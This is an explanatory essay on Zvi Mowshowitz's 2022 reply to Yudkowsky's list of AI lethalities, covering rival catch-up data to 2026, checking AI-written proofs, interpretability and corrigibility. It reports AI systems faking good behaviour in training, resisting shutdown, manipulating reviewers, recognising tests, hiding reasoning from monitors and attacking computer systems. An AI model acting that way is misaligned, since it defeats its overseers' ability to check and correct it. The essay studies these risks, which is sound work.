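# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2022 writing on AI risk, before his weekly AI series

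## Background: Mowshowitz's blog and Yudkowsky's list

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, now deals mostly with artificial intelligence. In early 2022 its regular subject was Covid. On 13 June 2022 he published "On A List of Lethalities", a point-by-point answer to an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Mowshowitz wrote little else about AI that year. In February 2023 he began the weekly roundups, numbered from "AI #1", that most readers now know him for.

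### From card games to Covid

Mowshowitz first became known for playing Magic: The Gathering, a fantasy card game in which players build their own decks. He won Pro Tour Tokyo in 2001, reached the top eight at three other Pro Tour events, wrote columns about the game and interned with the team that develops it, according to MTG Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz*. He entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. As a teenager with little pocket money, he built decks from other players' cast-off cards and won with them, according to Hackett and Roberts (2020) in *A kind of 'Magic'*. Game companies later asked him to test unreleased games, and several times he found a flaw that guaranteed victory.

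He later worked for the professional gambling industry in Las Vegas and for the trading firm Jane Street. He was then chief executive of MetaMed, a start-up that sold personalised medical research and closed in 2015. When Hackett and Roberts met him in 2020, he was designing a digital card game called Emergents. None of these jobs was in AI research, but MetaMed brought him close to people who worried about AI, because his co-founder Michael Vassar had come from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

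Mowshowitz's blog was at first about thinking and rationality. His early subjects included prediction markets and the ways large organisations warp the people inside them. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose group of people who try to reason explicitly from evidence and probability, and copies of his posts appear on LessWrong, the forum where much of that community talks.

Mowshowitz warned friends and coworkers about Covid early, but he published nothing about it until 2 March 2020 because, he later said, he wondered who he was to say something. In one of the posts that followed, he dismissed a popular forecasting model as "obvious nonsense". On 17 April 2020 he wrote the first post in what became a weekly series, though he had not planned one.

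In the weekly posts, Mowshowitz usually gave the latest case and death counts and predicted the next week's. He then went through the news under headings such as "Public Health Twitter Is Not Okay", from autumn 2022, quoting a tweet or an article and answering it directly underneath, often with sarcasm. Larger questions, such as the Omicron variant or long Covid, got their own posts. He was not an epidemiologist, but he read other people's data and arguments quickly and stated his own judgement and how confident he was in it. The AI series later took a similar form.

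### A reader of the AI debate

Mowshowitz was in much the same position on AI risk. He opened his June 2022 response by saying that he did not work in AI safety, lacked technical knowledge of the field and would in many ways be wrong. But he had long read Yudkowsky, and credited him with teaching him, by example over years, some "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail.

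Mowshowitz had earlier commented on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), which attacked attempts to date the arrival of AGI by comparing computers with brains. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made such an estimate in 1988, and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy had a newer one centred on 2050. Yudkowsky objected that the first AGI would use computation differently from a brain, just as it would use energy differently, so the amount of computation a brain uses is very weak evidence about the date. Methods also change without notice. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computing power into better results. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters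 should expect two years' warning at most.

He wrote the essay as a dialogue, and its tone is weary. A character called Humbali keeps insisting that anyone unsure of a forecast should move it toward the forecasts of respectable people. The Eliezer character sighs, calls himself "grandpa" and complains about an endless supply of slightly different wrong arguments.

One reader commented that the condescension made the essay hard to get through and its ideas hard to take as seriously as they perhaps deserved. Mowshowitz replied that he thought Yudkowsky was trying to convey a single core idea, short in itself, that every short statement had so far failed to get across. He thought the essays worked better as examples from which a reader could build an "Inner Eliezer", a mental model that could produce the arguments on its own. In his view, tone and repetition were part of the examples because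 both help a reader work out what is generating the text, and removing them would hide that evidence. He conceded that the result was "super annoying" to read. A politer version would take Yudkowsky far more effort, so someone else would have to write it, and Mowshowitz admitted that he felt an urge to try.

Others in the thread were less persuaded. One thought Mowshowitz was overinterpreting, and that Yudkowsky was just desperate after thirteen years of failing to get through. Another felt that much of the essay's force came from a deliberately stupid character. Mowshowitz's claim is easiest to accept as advice about reading, since exasperation helps show which objections an author has met too often and which points he thinks matter. It is much weaker as evidence about AI, because people who are wrong get exasperated too. In June 2022 Mowshowitz returned to the comment and said that most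 of it still applied. He added that the world had got a rant instead of a better essay, which he took as a sign of how badly it was failing to face the problem. A commenter answered that people rant all the time, including when they are mistaken.

### What Yudkowsky published

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) explained why he wrote it as a list. He had tried and failed several times to write an orderly account of why AGI would kill everyone. He wrote that people have different ideas of why humanity would survive, each wants a different point answered first, and some get loudly upset when it isn't. So on 5 June 2022 he posted "a poorly organized list of individual rants" rather than publish nothing.

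Yudkowsky begins with three points that set the terms of the discussion, numbered -3 to -1 to separate them from the main list. In the first, he takes two ideas for granted. The orthogonality thesis holds that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent system need not have any goal that humans would recognise as good. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give reasons to seek power, since resources and continued existence help achieve almost any goal.

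Yudkowsky's second point sets a very low bar for alignment, which generally means getting an AI to act as its makers intend. He would accept an AGI that carries out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not demand perfect agreement with human values or mathematical proof of safety, and he is impatient with anyone who thinks he does.

Yudkowsky's third point is that the problem is solvable in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares this to neural networks, which for decades mostly used a fragile function called the sigmoid at each unit. Researchers later found that a far simpler function, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, works much better. He thinks alignment may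 have similarly simple answers, but doubts that anyone will find them in time.

The list has 43 points. Section A (1 to 9) argues that the problem is deadly and that nobody can opt out of it. Section B covers the technical difficulties: the leap from safe training to dangerous use (B.1, points 10 to 15), getting a chosen goal into a system (B.2, 16 to 24), seeing what goes on inside it (B.3, 25 to 33) and schemes that Yudkowsky considers unworkable (B.4, 34 to 36). Section C (37 to 43) is about the people working on the problem. He wrote many of the points to contradict particular beliefs, so they overlap and do not form one chain of deduction. The underlying argument goes roughly as follows.

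1. AI will not stop at the human level, and a system far above it could defeat humanity. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Yudkowsky's usual picture of an attack involves an AI that orders proteins over the internet, gets an unwitting person to mix them, and so obtains microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what such a system could manage.

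2. The first serious failure is also the last. People normally solve hard problems by failing repeatedly and learning from it. Researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems, but they cannot correct a mistake that has already killed them. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try" and traces most of the danger to it.

3. There is a deadline, and only a dangerous system can remove it. The chips that run AI (GPUs) are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others can too. If the leaders hold back, they only delay this. Someone therefore has to perform a pivotal act, an action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, which he says he does not actually advocate; it marks roughly how much power the job would take. A system too weak to be dangerous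 is also too weak for this. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarks, and will not stop Facebook's AI laboratory.

4. Good behaviour learned in safe conditions has to survive in dangerous ones. Nobody can train a lethal system by letting it act and marking down the outputs that kill people. Developers have to train at a harmless level and hope that the results carry over. Some problems will not appear until late. A system that fakes good behaviour is one example, and if it is a typical one, about half of the remaining problems first turn up after it does. Yudkowsky expects patches made in toy settings to break.

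5. Training a system on a goal does not make it want that goal. Evolution selected human ancestors strictly for passing on their genes, and it produced people who use contraception. The training signal is faulty as well, since human raters make systematic errors and a system can score highly by fooling them. A false belief leads to bad predictions, which training then corrects, but no such correction reaches a goal that fits the test cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Abilities should therefore spread to new situations further than alignment does. Nor can developers easily fall back on corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Almost any goal gives a reason to resist, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent without that reason.

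6. Nobody can check the result. Interpretability is research that tries to read what a neural network computes from its internal numbers, and in Yudkowsky's view it could not yet answer whether a system was planning to kill its makers. A positive answer would not by itself help anyone build a system that had no such plan. Training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Checking the AI's proposals fails too, he argues, since a plan whose effects people can fully work out in advance comes from a system weaker than they are.

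The argument depends mostly on the second and third steps together. Yudkowsky grants that a time limit with unlimited safe retries, or a single try with unlimited time, would each be a terrible challenge by historical standards, but his near-certainty comes from having both constraints. Anyone who rejects the deadline can accept the other five steps and still be more hopeful. Mowshowitz found the deadline the least convincing of the ten claims in his summary of the list.

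The fifth step relies heavily on human evolution. Yudkowsky expected the objection that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score, differs from natural selection. He answers that evolution is the only known example of an optimising process that produced general intelligence. That is a reason to take the evolutionary example seriously, but one example doesn't establish how a rather different process will turn out.

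Section C is about people rather than machines, and Yudkowsky's anger is clearest here. He writes that AI safety researchers mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He says no organisation has a plan that holds up when he first looks at it. He also considers it a bad sign that, twenty-one years after he started, nobody else had written the list. Outsiders can assess the technical sections by their arguments, but to accept these judgements they must largely trust his ability to tell good work from bad.

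Yudkowsky's list had about 929 points and 708 comments in one archived count, the highest score of any LessWrong post from 2022. Other alignment researchers wrote long replies, including Paul Christiano on 19 June and members of DeepMind's alignment team in August. Mowshowitz had replied before either, eight days after the list appeared.

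## The June 2022 response and its doubt about the time limit

### A commissioned answer

Mowshowitz had not planned to answer the list. He worried about wasting his and his readers' time and about making stupid errors. But many people thought a response from him would be valuable, and anonymous sponsors paid for his time. He took their willingness to pay as evidence that the post was worth writing, and said he would be happy to be sponsored this way again.

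He put his conclusions first because he expected many readers to stop before the end of the post, which LessWrong estimated would take 54 minutes to read. He then went through Yudkowsky's points in order and gave a verdict on each. Many of the verdicts are just "Yes, obviously." Others run to several paragraphs, including a long digression on whether eager youngsters or cynical veterans solve hard problems.

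He also tried to reconstruct the thinking behind Yudkowsky's points as well as judge whether each was right. He thought they all came from one consistent picture of the situation, which a useful summary would rebuild. This reduced 43 overlapping points to ten claims and made it much easier to see where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. The reconstruction is partly his own, though. He acknowledged that the seventh claim, about safety work doing harm, is not explicit in the list, but he thought it followed.

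### The ten claims

| | Claim | Mowshowitz's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | A powerful, unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone, and nobody gets a second chance. | Full agreement |
| M2 | Every known pivotal act needs a powerful AGI. Weak systems cannot do the job. | Broad agreement, with hope that someone finds another path |
| M3 | AGI arrives roughly on schedule, safe or not, unless a pivotal act stops it. Within two years of the first group able to build one, five more can. | Least convinced |
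| M4 | Powerful AGI is so different from weak AGI that safety methods for the weak kind fail on it. | Full agreement |
| M5 | Most safety ideas and most safety work do nothing to produce a safe, powerful AGI. | Full agreement |
| M6 | Nobody has a plan. Nobody but Yudkowsky seems to understand the problem well enough to explain it, and people who can't explain it can't do useful work on it. | Broad agreement, though other valuable people may exist |
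| M7 | Most safety efforts turn into capabilities work, research that makes AI more powerful, and so far the whole attempt has done more harm than good. | Full agreement, with an exclamation mark |
| M8 | Nobody knows what goes on inside these systems, and any understanding would break down once developers used it in training. | Broad agreement, though he felt unable to judge future progress |
| M9 | People could solve the problem if failure didn't kill everyone and they had enough time. They have neither, and an attempt too weak to kill anyone does not show whether a solution works. | Full agreement |
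| M10 | Therefore, doom. | Follows from the other nine, and the risk is unacceptable even if his doubts are right |

Mowshowitz's full agreement with M9 is a little awkward, because M9 includes the claim that there isn't enough time, and he doubts the claim that supports it. He probably accepts that some limit exists and doubts only that it is as short as two years. He says much the same in his comments on the individual points.

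M10 also follows less strictly from the other nine claims than Mowshowitz allowed. M2 covers only known pivotal acts, so a reader could accept all nine claims and still hope for an unknown one. Mowshowitz had that hope himself. He gave no probability of doom, though a commenter asked for one. He thought his doubts mostly didn't change what people needed to do.

### What depends on the time limit

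The two years in M3 begin when the first group becomes able to build an AGI that could destroy the world. Mowshowitz called the period after that point the "endgame" and set aside the question of when it would start. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 can therefore agree about M3.

If M3 is false, humanity still gets only one critical try, but the leading group may have much longer to prepare for it. Mowshowitz guessed that ordinary human effort could probably solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries, though it would still be very hard. He thought having to succeed both quickly and on the first try made it "all but impossible". A developer ten years ahead of everyone else could leave its most dangerous system switched off and spend years studying weaker ones. If it were only six months ahead, waiting would mostly leave the decision to the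 next group.

Other parts of the list also rely on M3. For example, Yudkowsky argued that discovering a murderous plan inside an AI would not save anyone, because a careful laboratory would refuse to run the system and a careless one would build its own two years later. Mowshowitz noticed that this argument holds only if Facebook's AI laboratory is always within two years of DeepMind.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky based the deadline on the spread of chips and better algorithms, which over time would let weaker groups with smaller shares of the world's computing power build the dangerous system. In his view, only a worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove the deadline. He added that people who openly disdained talk of AGI safety ran some of the large groups.

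These are good reasons to expect any fixed capability to spread eventually, but they do not show how fast, and Yudkowsky does not explain how he arrived at his figures of two years and five groups. Elsewhere in the list he writes of someone else destroying the world "in six months or three years", so the two-year figure is best read as a rough judgement.

### Mowshowitz's case against it

Mowshowitz wrote "This is NOT obvious to me" next to Yudkowsky's statement of the deadline. He thought the claim relied on assumptions about how people would reach AGI and how the knowledge would spread.

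Expecting five more groups to follow within two years assumes, among other things, that no deep insights are left to find, that several groups will find them independently, or that they will leak quickly in a form others can use. Mowshowitz saw no reason to be confident of any of these. The first group might have some "secret sauce" that it had not published and nobody had stolen. He connected this with Yudkowsky's claim that general intelligence has a simple core, which he also doubted. A simple core would presumably be easier for others to rediscover.

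The followers also need to be competent. A team that has read how a system works may still lack the unwritten know-how to build it, or the money or willingness to work at the necessary scale. M3 is demanding because five followers, the second group through the sixth, must all overcome these obstacles within the two years.

Mowshowitz admitted that rivals sometimes finish close together, as several groups had just done with systems that make images from written descriptions. But he pointed to discoveries that people could have made at any time and didn't, to things that everyone did badly for years, and to inventors who explained their innovation to people who ignored it. He named no examples of these, so his point is hard to assess. Rivals are also less likely to overlook something valuable once a company has shown that it is possible, because they then know what to look for. His point is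 stronger for a discovery that its owners keep secret.

The remaining concern was theft, and Mowshowitz inferred from Yudkowsky's other writing that much of the fear was about someone stealing the code and removing its safeguards. He agreed that security would matter, but argued that a thief would have to know what to steal and be able to use it. He wrote that he was "done assuming such competencies will exist at all".

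One commenter replied that the thief to worry about was China rather than Facebook. Keeping China out would mean practically never connecting the system to the internet, hiring guards one could somehow trust, and keeping the cleaners away from the computers. Even that might work for only a few years. This is a fair answer to the first half of Mowshowitz's point, because a capable state needs only one good team of thieves. If they stole a finished model, they could run it with chips and fairly ordinary engineering, but if they stole only the training code, they would still have to repeat the training.

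Mowshowitz did not claim to have refuted the time limit. He called Yudkowsky's scenario neither impossible nor "even all that unlikely". He thought some time limit would remain in any case, because a leading group could misjudge its lead and people inside it would have their own reasons not to wait.

### Does anyone need a pivotal act?

Yudkowsky's answer to the deadline is a pivotal act, which he thinks no weak, safe system could carry out. He argues that if there were an easy way to do it, people could use it now without waiting for AI.

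Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but he wasn't convinced that every possible pivotal act was as hard as burning all the world's GPUs. He pointed out that people can do dangerous thinking without an AGI's help and might manage one themselves. If he had such an idea and thought it would work, he would not publish it. He therefore considered the lack of public proposals weak evidence that no such idea existed, particularly since the people searching probably shared the same blind spots.

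This is reasonable up to a point, but secrecy would prevent outsiders from knowing whether anyone had a good idea. A commenter suggested a private essay contest to get around this problem. Trusted experts would read the proposals, publish the harmless but useful ones, and take the promising ones to people with the resources to pursue them.

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejected the idea of a pivotal act altogether. His reply, published six days after Mowshowitz's, began with 19 agreements, several of them grim. He expected little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and he thought that getting the world not to build powerful AI would take a kind of coordination that has often failed in easier cases. In the comments he put the risk of humanity losing control of its future through AI at about 20%. He then listed 27 disagreements, which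 he said he mostly stated without argument.

Christiano thought that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, so no single act would have to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly enough to change people's minds, and use up the "free energy", meaning the openings that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

Christiano also considered Yudkowsky's alternative politically unrealistic. He argued that a laboratory strong enough to take away everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He granted that restricting AI through ordinary policy would be an unusual success historically, but he thought its chances were much higher than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival.

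A commenter found a gap in the argument about free energy. An out-of-control AI might break into nuclear weapons systems or release self-copying machines across national borders. The owners of an aligned AI would probably forbid it to do either, even in defence, so it might be less free to act than an equally capable out-of-control AI. Christiano's approach also depends on careful groups staying near the front, which becomes harder if five more groups catch up within two years, because any one of them could be careless.

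### Learning before the critical try

Christiano disputed how much researchers could learn before the two years began, but not the two-year figure itself. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often conflated this with a claim Christiano rejected, that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, interpretability standards they could not yet meet, and theoretical questions they could not yet answer. However, he said, nothing would force companies to solve these problems before building AGI, since a company can sell a valuable product without doing so. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but had a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

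Yudkowsky had written that people could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Christiano's objection therefore applies more strongly to Mowshowitz's summary than to the original, because under M9 an attempt that can't kill people isn't a real attempt. Mowshowitz was less absolute on the individual points. He thought researchers could easily get an AI to fake good behaviour while it was still safe, but he doubted that a fix found there would still work in a dangerous system.

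Much of this depends on how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. Christiano expected systems to become more intelligent gradually as developers kept training them, so lessons from one generation would mostly carry over to the next. Yudkowsky expected sharp gains in ability, which would make the earlier lessons unreliable. If Christiano is right, alignment research done in the years before the endgame is also useful, so a two-year deadline is less severe even if M3 is true.

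### How quickly rivals catch up

Nobody can test M3 directly until someone builds the kind of AGI it describes. The closest available substitute is how long rival developers take to match the best existing model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and its score of 150.0 put it ahead of the other companies' models at the time. At least five other developers had passed that score by 20 April 2026:

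| Developer | First model in Epoch's data above GPT-5 | Release date | Score | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 8.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 | 8.4 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 8.4 |

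Five followers, including Facebook's owner, Meta, caught up in under nine months. They could have taken twice as long and still met Yudkowsky's two-year deadline. Alibaba may not count as the fifth, because the scores are estimates and its lead over GPT-5 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Open-weight models can also push the number of groups with a given capability far beyond five, because their developers publish the trained numbers that make up each model and anyone with enough chips can run it. Epoch found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This test was lenient, since Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six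 months.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a lag of about two months. The model fell furthest behind on tests that DeepSeek's report had left out. It scored 44% on a private programming test, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 90% on a well-known public science test, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

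More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test in September. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

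These numbers weaken Mowshowitz's argument about competence and resources, because a large advantage in resources produced a lead of only months. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in April 2026 a Zhipu model scored 149.9 on Epoch's index, almost level with GPT-5, and in October another Zhipu model was the strongest open-weight model in cyber capabilities.

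Some evidence supports him. Google has plenty of money, chips and talent, but Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes it as unable to keep pace with the front-runners. In an informal survey about AI coding tools, under one per cent of respondents preferred Google's Gemini, and several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's Claude. This looks like a difference in the sort of team skill Mowshowitz had in mind, which a general index can miss. But it is much smaller than a gap that would keep Google from building an AGI for years.

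All of this is indirect evidence about AGI, partly because of how lag is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current position. Most published figures are backward-looking, whereas M3 is a forecast about followers. The GPT-5 count measures how long the followers took to catch up, but only with one model they have already overtaken.

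The followers have also had help that the builder of an AGI might not give them. Companies sell access to their models, and rivals can train their own systems on the answers, a technique called distillation. DW reported accusations of intellectual property theft as China narrowed its gap with the United States from as much as five years to a few months. A company could prevent distillation by keeping its AGI to itself, but the AGI could still be stolen. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the real gap may be wider than the gap between released models.

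More importantly, today's rivals are mostly improving on methods the whole field knows. Their record is a fair guide if AGI comes from improving those methods further, and Yudkowsky's two years may even be an overestimate in that case. But if AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet, we can't infer much from that record about how quickly the idea would spread. Mowshowitz's argument about a hidden insight is therefore much stronger than his argument about incompetent followers.

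The leader could also widen its lead by using its AI to do the research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may already be widening for this reason. Such a lead could make M3 false without making anyone safer. A company whose AI was rapidly improving its successors might be years ahead of its rivals and still have only weeks between a harmless system and a lethal one. The extra time would help only if the company stopped to use it, and Mowshowitz had already warned that people inside the company would push not to wait.

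## The technical disagreements and how they look in 2026

Mowshowitz's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the time limit, but he had smaller ones. In his comments on individual points, he often wrote "Yes" and then added that the problem might be a little less hopeless than it sounded. Four of these comments concern problems that people have learned something about since 2022: checking an AGI's work, reading its internal workings, getting it to accept shutdown, and training it on human ratings.

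### Checking an AI's work

Yudkowsky argued that people can't make a powerful AGI safe by inspecting its proposals before acting on them, because it considers options that people don't and its proposals take effect in a world that nobody fully understands. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, writing about manipulation, he imagined showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century. They could study a correct design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know.

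Mowshowitz agreed that nobody could check every option an AGI had considered, but he thought it might be much easier to check the one it chose. His example was an AGI that is vastly better at mathematics than Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and occasionally cheats on a step in a proof. Tao might never have found its proofs, but he could read them and tell which were sound. Mowshowitz thought many practical problems were like this, since people can often understand a plan they would never have thought of. He made an exception for nanotechnology and protein folding, on which Yudkowsky's usual examples depend.

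One reader proposed asking a confined AI for a textbook on alignment as good as one ten Terence Taos could write in twenty years. Experts would check it, and the developers could reset the AI, have it write several more and compare them. The reader expected AI to surpass people at mathematics long before deception, because humans evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics. The best reply was that alignment requires understanding agents and deception more than proving difficult theorems, so an AI able to write the textbook would probably have the dangerous knowledge as well.

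An AI that finds proofs people couldn't find now exists. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a count in which the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

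People found mistakes quickly, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Manuscripts with Lean code are in one way even easier to check than Mowshowitz imagined, because nobody has to read the proof line by line.

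Someone still has to read the theorem, though, because Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If a careless programmer wrote "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", the statement in the code would be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the result, but a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed.

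For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the main result. In other cases the statement is long. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code had proved it.

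The same author isolated Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in case the AI-written code deleted files, then tried to run it and ran out of memory. Mowshowitz had worried about a more serious risk in checking AI output. People have to expose themselves to an AGI's output to check it, and he was highly confident that a much smarter AGI could manipulate anyone who read its text.

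The mathematics results support Mowshowitz's general point that checking a solution can be far easier than finding one, but they don't show whether people could check a pivotal act. A valid proof guarantees its theorem whatever else is true of the world, and the theorem is usually much shorter than the proof. Nobody knows how to state "this plan stops dangerous AGI and doesn't kill everyone" as a theorem. Even a good attempt would depend on assumptions about how people and machines behave outside the computer, and a mistake there might be impossible to undo.

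Understanding also matters more for plans than for theorems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote of what mathematicians could do "if and when" they understood the ideas in all the papers. They can accept a theorem before they understand the ideas behind it, but it would be reckless to carry out a plan for the whole world without understanding it.

Yudkowsky's claim was also limited to pivotal acts. He said that people can't check any output powerful enough for one. Mowshowitz recognised that the real question was whether people could check such an output, and he wasn't convinced that they couldn't. Any number of correct theorems would leave that question open unless some of them made a pivotal act possible. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, raised the possibility that OpenAI's system worked only because mathematics is checkable, and had no generality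 outside it. An AI like that would be comparatively safe but of little use for a pivotal act.

### Reading a network's insides

Mowshowitz's hope for interpretability came partly from conversations with Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field who co-founded Anthropic. Researchers had found some networks surprisingly readable. Many neurons "meant something", such as the presence of a curve at a particular place in an image. This suggested to him that developers might verify some of a network's inner properties, which Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to do in general. They might even train or select networks for the properties they wanted, although Mowshowitz saw at once that this could teach a network to defeat the measurement. He admitted he didn't have time to evaluate claims of progress in the field.

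He also questioned Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thoughts would be alien "on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky held that general intelligence has a simple core, and Mowshowitz suggested that if it does, people and AIs must share it, so the AI should be somewhat less alien. This is a fair question, but it gives only weak grounds for hope. Two systems could reason in the same basic way and still have very different concepts, and Mowshowitz himself doubted that the simple core existed.

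A commenter answered that researchers had so far understood parts of image recognition and some of the structure of small language models. To help with a lethal system, they would need to trace concepts through a huge network well enough to detect a plan to disable its operators and escape. The commenter added that this was getting harder because AI systems were becoming messier every year. Another reader pointed out that a neuron linked to deception might represent either "this deceives people" or "people will notice this deception". If researchers saw that neuron discourage a plan, they couldn't tell whether the AI was avoiding deception or only avoiding getting caught.

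Since then, two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team had long tried to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together, but a complete account proved difficult. It now focuses on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

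The less ambitious work has had some success. Nanda and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, recognised tests so often that one alignment evaluation stopped working, and that interpretability researchers repaired it. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal numbers into readable text, and has found thoughts that never appear in the model's output. The company now uses tools of this sort as the basis for monitoring its deployed models, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

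The commenter was also right that some things would get harder. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for wanting better ways to look inside models.

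Anthropic's researchers now use interpretability to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems. This work is much closer to Yudkowsky's question, "So was it planning how to kill us or not?", than finding neurons that detect curves. It is still easier than what he wanted, because the researchers already know which episode to examine. A monitor has to catch a plan that nobody has noticed yet.

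Mowshowitz was right overall that partial readability would be useful, but it fell as far short as the commenter said. Yudkowsky's other objection also remains, which is that finding a murderous plan in one system doesn't tell anyone how to build a system without one. Anthropic's team hopes to make progress on this by tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes in training.

### Corrigibility and coherent extrapolated volition

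Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, is hard to produce because almost any goal gives the AI a reason to resist. Rewarding it for shutdown instead gives it a reason to get itself switched off. MIRI looked for a formula that avoided both problems but didn't find one. Yudkowsky compared training an AI to be corrigible to training a system that understands arithmetic to say, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn that answer and then go wrong on new problems.

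Mowshowitz agreed that corrigibility was "super weird" and thought that over 99% of people needed to hear how difficult it was. He still called himself a mild optimist, because some people are corrigible in roughly the right way. They care more about keeping a decision procedure working than about whether it decides in their favour.

A president who believes in elections campaigns hard to stay in office but leaves if she loses, and she wants her successors to do the same. She has no reason to rig the vote in either direction, so she avoids both of the failures that troubled MIRI. Mowshowitz suggested that such people may treat the voters' decision as evidence. If voters freely remove her, perhaps she ought to go, but she would learn nothing from a result she had arranged herself.

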